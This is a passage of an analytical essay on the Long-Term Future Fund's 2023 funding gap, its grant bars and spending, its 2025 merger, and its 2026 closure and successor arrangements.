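The commenter Michael St Jules questioned Parikh on this point. Parikh did not know what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money, but took its earlier large grants and its offer of matching as some evidence that it thought its other options were worse. St Jules replied that Open Philanthropy was planning to give the funds less from then on, and compared the match to the large final grant it had made when it stopped funding criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy had also recently raised its standard for longtermist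 grants, and about half of its earlier ones would not have met the new standard. St Jules thought it plausible that the LTFF no longer met it either.

Zabel warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement, which weakens Parikh's argument. But Zabel also wrote that the funds had often supported projects that seemed valuable and that Open Philanthropy had not come across itself. The small overlap between the two organisations' stronger applicants also suggests that the money would reach different people, though it doesn't show that those people would do better work.

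The LTFF used up Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million match by 21 December, over a month before the offer expired. If one donor had not given, later donors could have claimed the same matching money, so an individual gift may have attracted nothing extra from Open Philanthropy. Donors as a group did bring the full $3.5 million into the LTFF. But on Zabel's account, that money probably came out of other longtermist projects, so filling part of the LTFF's gap left those projects with less.

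## Tests of the gap: rejected applications, money raised and the closure

Donors who read in 2023 that the LTFF was $4.1 million short could not see the applications behind that figure. In August, the managers partly made up for this with an exercise that matched each level of the funding bar to an amount of money. Later records show how much the fund raised, how quickly the managers spent it and how much was left when the fund closed.

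### What the missing money would have bought

Parikh ranked every application from the previous six months by average score, then added up the costs from the top to see how far down the list a given budget would reach. Parikh and Zhang picked applications at random from each part of the ranking, and Zhang blended and altered them to hide who had applied. The table gives an example of what each budget would add, as the Long-Term Future Fund described it to donors. The last column subtracts the $2.1 million that the managers expected to receive over six months, including matching.

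| Budget for six months | Bar | Example of a project it would add | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability | None |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $2.9M |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research field after an earlier grant produced little | $5.4M |
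| $10M | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think very useful | $7.9M |

The bar was 2.9 when the managers published these tiers. It had been 2.5 from November 2022 to July 2023, and 2.0 before that.

Lowering the bar from 2.5 to 2.0 nearly doubles the gap, and the extra projects look weaker. A donor who accepted all the managers' scores but preferred a higher bar could therefore think the gap was much smaller than the managers did. Zhang described a common borderline case in which a recent graduate of a leading university has a mentor who is excited about their project, but the managers find it unconvincing. A typical application of this kind would score between 2.0 and 2.5, so whether the fund was short of money for such people depended on which of its past standards it used.

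The August exercise also gives a lower figure than the appeal that followed it. Funding everything above 2.5 cost $5 million in the exercise, but the appeal asked for $6 million using what seems to be the same bar. The appeal also referred donors to the $5 million tier to see what their money would buy. Replacing the $6 million with $5 million, and keeping the $200,000 for operating costs, reduces the gap from $4.1 million to $3.1 million.

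The true gap may have been even smaller. The managers said their reserves and firm promises came to roughly $1 million, but the appeal counted only new donations and matching as income. Any part of that $1 million already in the bank should have been subtracted from the gap. The calculation also assumed that applications would keep arriving at the same rate, but they fell by about a sixth over the following year.

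Two later lists describe marginal grants in more detail. In November 2023 Parikh and Zhang described ten applications that the fund had narrowly rejected, again with the details changed, which would have cost $467,000 in total. One was $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to move into AI safety. Another was $10,000 for a British think-tank fellow, mainly to hire an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the American government require a green card. One manager told a reader that grants just above the funding bar looked much the same. After the fund lowered its bar, Zhang and colleagues advised donors to treat the list as projects it would now narrowly accept.

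The Long-Term Future Fund published nine more examples in late 2024, worth $566,000. These applicants look stronger on paper. One had advised DNA synthesis companies and government agencies on security, and another needed $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic AI risk. But the list mixed narrow rejections with narrow acceptances, and a reader complained that it didn't distinguish between them. Neither list gives the total cost of all the near misses. The lists show that the managers had plausible uses for another few hundred thousand dollars, much less than the gap they had announced.

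### How far to trust the ranking

Scores well below the current bar were inexact, so the order of those applications meant little. The managers also used the scale differently. One manager often gave a low positive score to a project that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change it if others felt strongly. These problems most affect the lower tiers and the largest estimates of the gap.

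The ranking counted the full cost of each application, although some applicants found money elsewhere. One biosecurity researcher applied for a year's stipend but secured most of it from another source while the LTFF was still deciding, so the fund paid only a $17,000 top-up. Zhang and Parikh listed some of the fund's best grants in their appeal, but thought any one of those projects would have had a fairly high chance of finding money in some form without the LTFF.

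Managers could also fund more projects from the same budget by offering applicants less than they had requested. In the comments on the EA Funds update of August 2023, a volunteer organiser suggested asking promising applicants for a version of their project at a third of the cost. Parikh replied that the managers did adjust budgets, but worried that applicants might accept a bad offer because they felt unable to refuse it. The organiser answered that 30% of a budget would be much better than a rejection. Many stipends had little room for cuts, though, because the applicants could earn more in other jobs.

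The same people scored the applications, chose the bar and asked for the money, though they were fairly frank about what could be wrong with their judgement. Zhang and Parikh warned donors that small grants might keep talented people out of more useful jobs in technology, policy or universities. Pooling donations also left decisions to a few people, and the managers had less control over a grantee than an employer has over its staff, so they might fail to stop a harmful project. Zhang and Parikh did not expect to solve any of these problems, but they hoped to fix the LTFF's lack of a technical expert in biosecurity. When LessWrong users asked for an assurance that the fund would not pay for work that made things worse, several managers replied that they could not give a strong one.

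The managers said they were working with outside investigators to assess past grants, which would have been a useful check on their scores. Donors also needed to know what larger organisations would do with the same money. In November 2023 Parikh admitted having little idea which projects those organisations were cutting, and was thinking of investigating. If those projects were better than the ones the LTFF was rejecting, donors should have funded them first.

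### Money raised and money spent

By 13 September 2023, two weeks after publishing its appeal, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises. Matching brought this to $3.3 million, enough to spend $550,000 a month for six months. Zhang told donors that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" but could still make good use of more money.

Donations then slowed. Donors gave about $180,000 in the ten weeks or so after the September update, bringing the total counted towards the match to $1.28 million in November, when Zhang put the chance of using up Open Philanthropy's offer at about 60%. They gave another $470,000 in the next month, and the total reached the $1.75 million limit by 21 December. This fits the view that much of the summer's shortage arose because many donors wait until the end of the year to give, although the appeal itself may have persuaded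 some to give early.

With matching, the LTFF now had $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it wanted. It spent the money much more slowly than planned.

| Period | Amount per month | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $760,000 | Paid out |
| August 2023 to January 2024 | $1,000,000 | The managers' target, before operating costs |
| August 2023 to January 2024 | About $410,000 | Estimate from award dates |
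| February to April 2024 | About $680,000 | Estimate from award dates |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $490,000 | Paid out |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $570,000 | Recommended |

The first row comes from the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, which records $12.16 million in payments over 16 months. The two estimates add $80,000 a month, for grants that the fund left undated or unpublished, to the total of the dated grants in the report for 2023–24. They are rough because an award date can fall some time after the managers decide.

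The target was about a third higher than the fund's average spending before the shortage. During the six months that the appeal was meant to cover, the LTFF awarded perhaps $2.5 million, or $410,000 a month, less than half of what the managers had said they could use well. Some of the shortfall was due to caution, as the managers raised the bar for grants several times because the fund was running out of cash. The bar peaked around September, and a large part of the matched money arrived near the end of the period. But the fund's monthly spending was also below the $550,000 that Zhang said it could afford in September, so lack of money was probably not the only thing slowing its grantmaking. Bergal left as chair that autumn, and Parikh had already warned that replacements would be hard to find.

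The fund's bar for grants fell after the money came in, and by the time Zhang and colleagues published their payout report in 2024, it was back to roughly its early 2023 level of 2.5. Parikh's ranking implied spending of about $830,000 a month at that bar. The estimate for February to April is $680,000 a month, and the fall in applications could account for most of the difference.

The acceptance rate gives more support to the managers' estimate. They accepted 50% of applications, excluding desk rejections, in the 16 months to April 2023 and 23.7% in the following 11 months. If they had still accepted half, they would have made 336 grants in the later period instead of 159. At the average size of about $39,600, the 336 grants would have cost $13.3 million, or $1.2 million a month. Parikh's ranking gives almost the same figure for a bar of 2.0, which applied for most of the earlier period.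 The managers therefore turned away many projects that they would once have funded, but this does not show whether the old standard was a good one.

### From the merger to the closure

Zhang made a more modest case for donations in late 2024, arguing that the LTFF needed "well over $1M annually" because $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work at typical stipends. Split evenly, this might support five to ten people changing careers and two to five established researchers working outside the AI companies. Zhang thought this was about the smallest scale at which the fund could do its job.

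This was a minimum, so it does not contradict the earlier target of $12 million a year. In 2023 the managers had worked out what it would cost to fund the good applications they had received. Zhang instead argued from the jobs that a fund like this ought to do, and admitted that the case was incomplete without a closer look at marginal grants and at other places to donate. Zhang gave no figure for a funding gap.

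By then the LTFF also had organisational problems. Effective Ventures, its parent charity, was winding down, and in April 2025 Parikh and colleagues announced that EA Funds would merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds made legally complicated grants in many countries and handled more than $10 million a year, but had only two full-time employees. Its leaders thought it was more likely to survive inside a larger organisation.

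Because of the move, EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and warned that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until August at the earliest. The announcement also said that a fund might need a new name if its staff changed substantially, and that this was most likely for the LTFF.

The managers closed the fund in August 2026. In the closing statement of the Long-Term Future Fund, Parikh gave several reasons:

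- **Other work.** The managers had found things to do that seemed more valuable than assessing small grants. Habryka, for instance, had just started a new funding platform.
- **Legal and reputational risk.** Some of Parikh's favourite grants went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, and caused disproportionate trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh had begun to avoid projects that the Centre would find hard to handle.
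- **More funders.** Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, which had been the LTFF's main territory.

Lack of money was not among the reasons given for the closure. In 2023 Zhang had written that if donations of $100,000 a month or less became normal, the managers would have to think seriously about shrinking the fund or shutting it down. When it closed, the LTFF had about $3.7 million left, enough for 12 to 17 months at the $220,000–320,000 a month it was probably paying out in its last years.

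The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the LTFF's remit, and $0.9 million for the successor fund. Around $2 million of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, which uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system of evaluators. If several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, including up to $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz, so the LTFF's contribution would be around a tenth of the total.

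Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's money because one of the fund's managers ran the platform. A reader of the closing statement replied that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

Almost all the LTFF's live applications moved to the platform, provided the applicants had agreed to share them. These applicants then waited for recommendations due around 23 October. Another reader pointed out that a new applicant might wait two to five months for an answer, compared with the LTFF's median of 29 days in 2022–23. Habryka expected later rounds to average about two months and planned to give some people budgets for immediate grants.

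The Transformative AI Fund took over the LTFF's permanently open application form and its small, early grants, which are typically below $150,000. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and promises public reports every quarter. Its scope is narrower, since it funds work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI.

### Money or grantmakers' time

The unspent $3.7 million suggests that by 2026 the LTFF lacked grantmakers more than money. Loïc Watine, the new director of EA Funds, wrote that April that some applicants had waited too long for decisions, especially where staff were overstretched, and that every fund needed a full-time leader. Other grantmakers also had trouble finding people. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended its recruitment deadline because too few candidates had applied. A commenter on the post had been told that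 grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years' experience, which would rule out many of the young people the field attracts.

Parikh disagreed that "evaluator hours" were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. In Parikh's view, the field had more need of people who could notice important ideas that everyone else had missed and act on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers were often badly placed to do this because they spent too little time on research or on building organisations. This is a reason to keep expert part-time managers, as the LTFF had always done, but those managers no longer had time to run it.

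EA Funds gave a third answer when it launched the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that the field lacked organisations able to absorb the coming money and founders to start them. But it also asked for donations to the new fund, which had about $1 million and said it could find good uses for several times as much. The managers of small grants were therefore reporting a funding gap again, although the field now had much more money.

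Money and staff time are also hard to separate, because somebody has to raise the money. The Animal Welfare Fund went from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million after little more than a year with full-time leadership. The LTFF's managers had spent almost no time on fundraising, and Watine thought EA Funds as a whole had done too little. Understaffing may therefore have caused some of the 2023 funding shortage. Zhang recognized at the time that the fund needed a good chair to attract money, but could hardly recruit one without promising that there would be enough money to give away.

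Much more money was on its way by late 2026. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. That money depends on the value of AI companies, much as the LTFF's donations had depended on cryptocurrency and technology shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. One person Chen consulted saw at least a 10% chance that the leading AI companies' value or revenue would fall by roughly 80% within two years.
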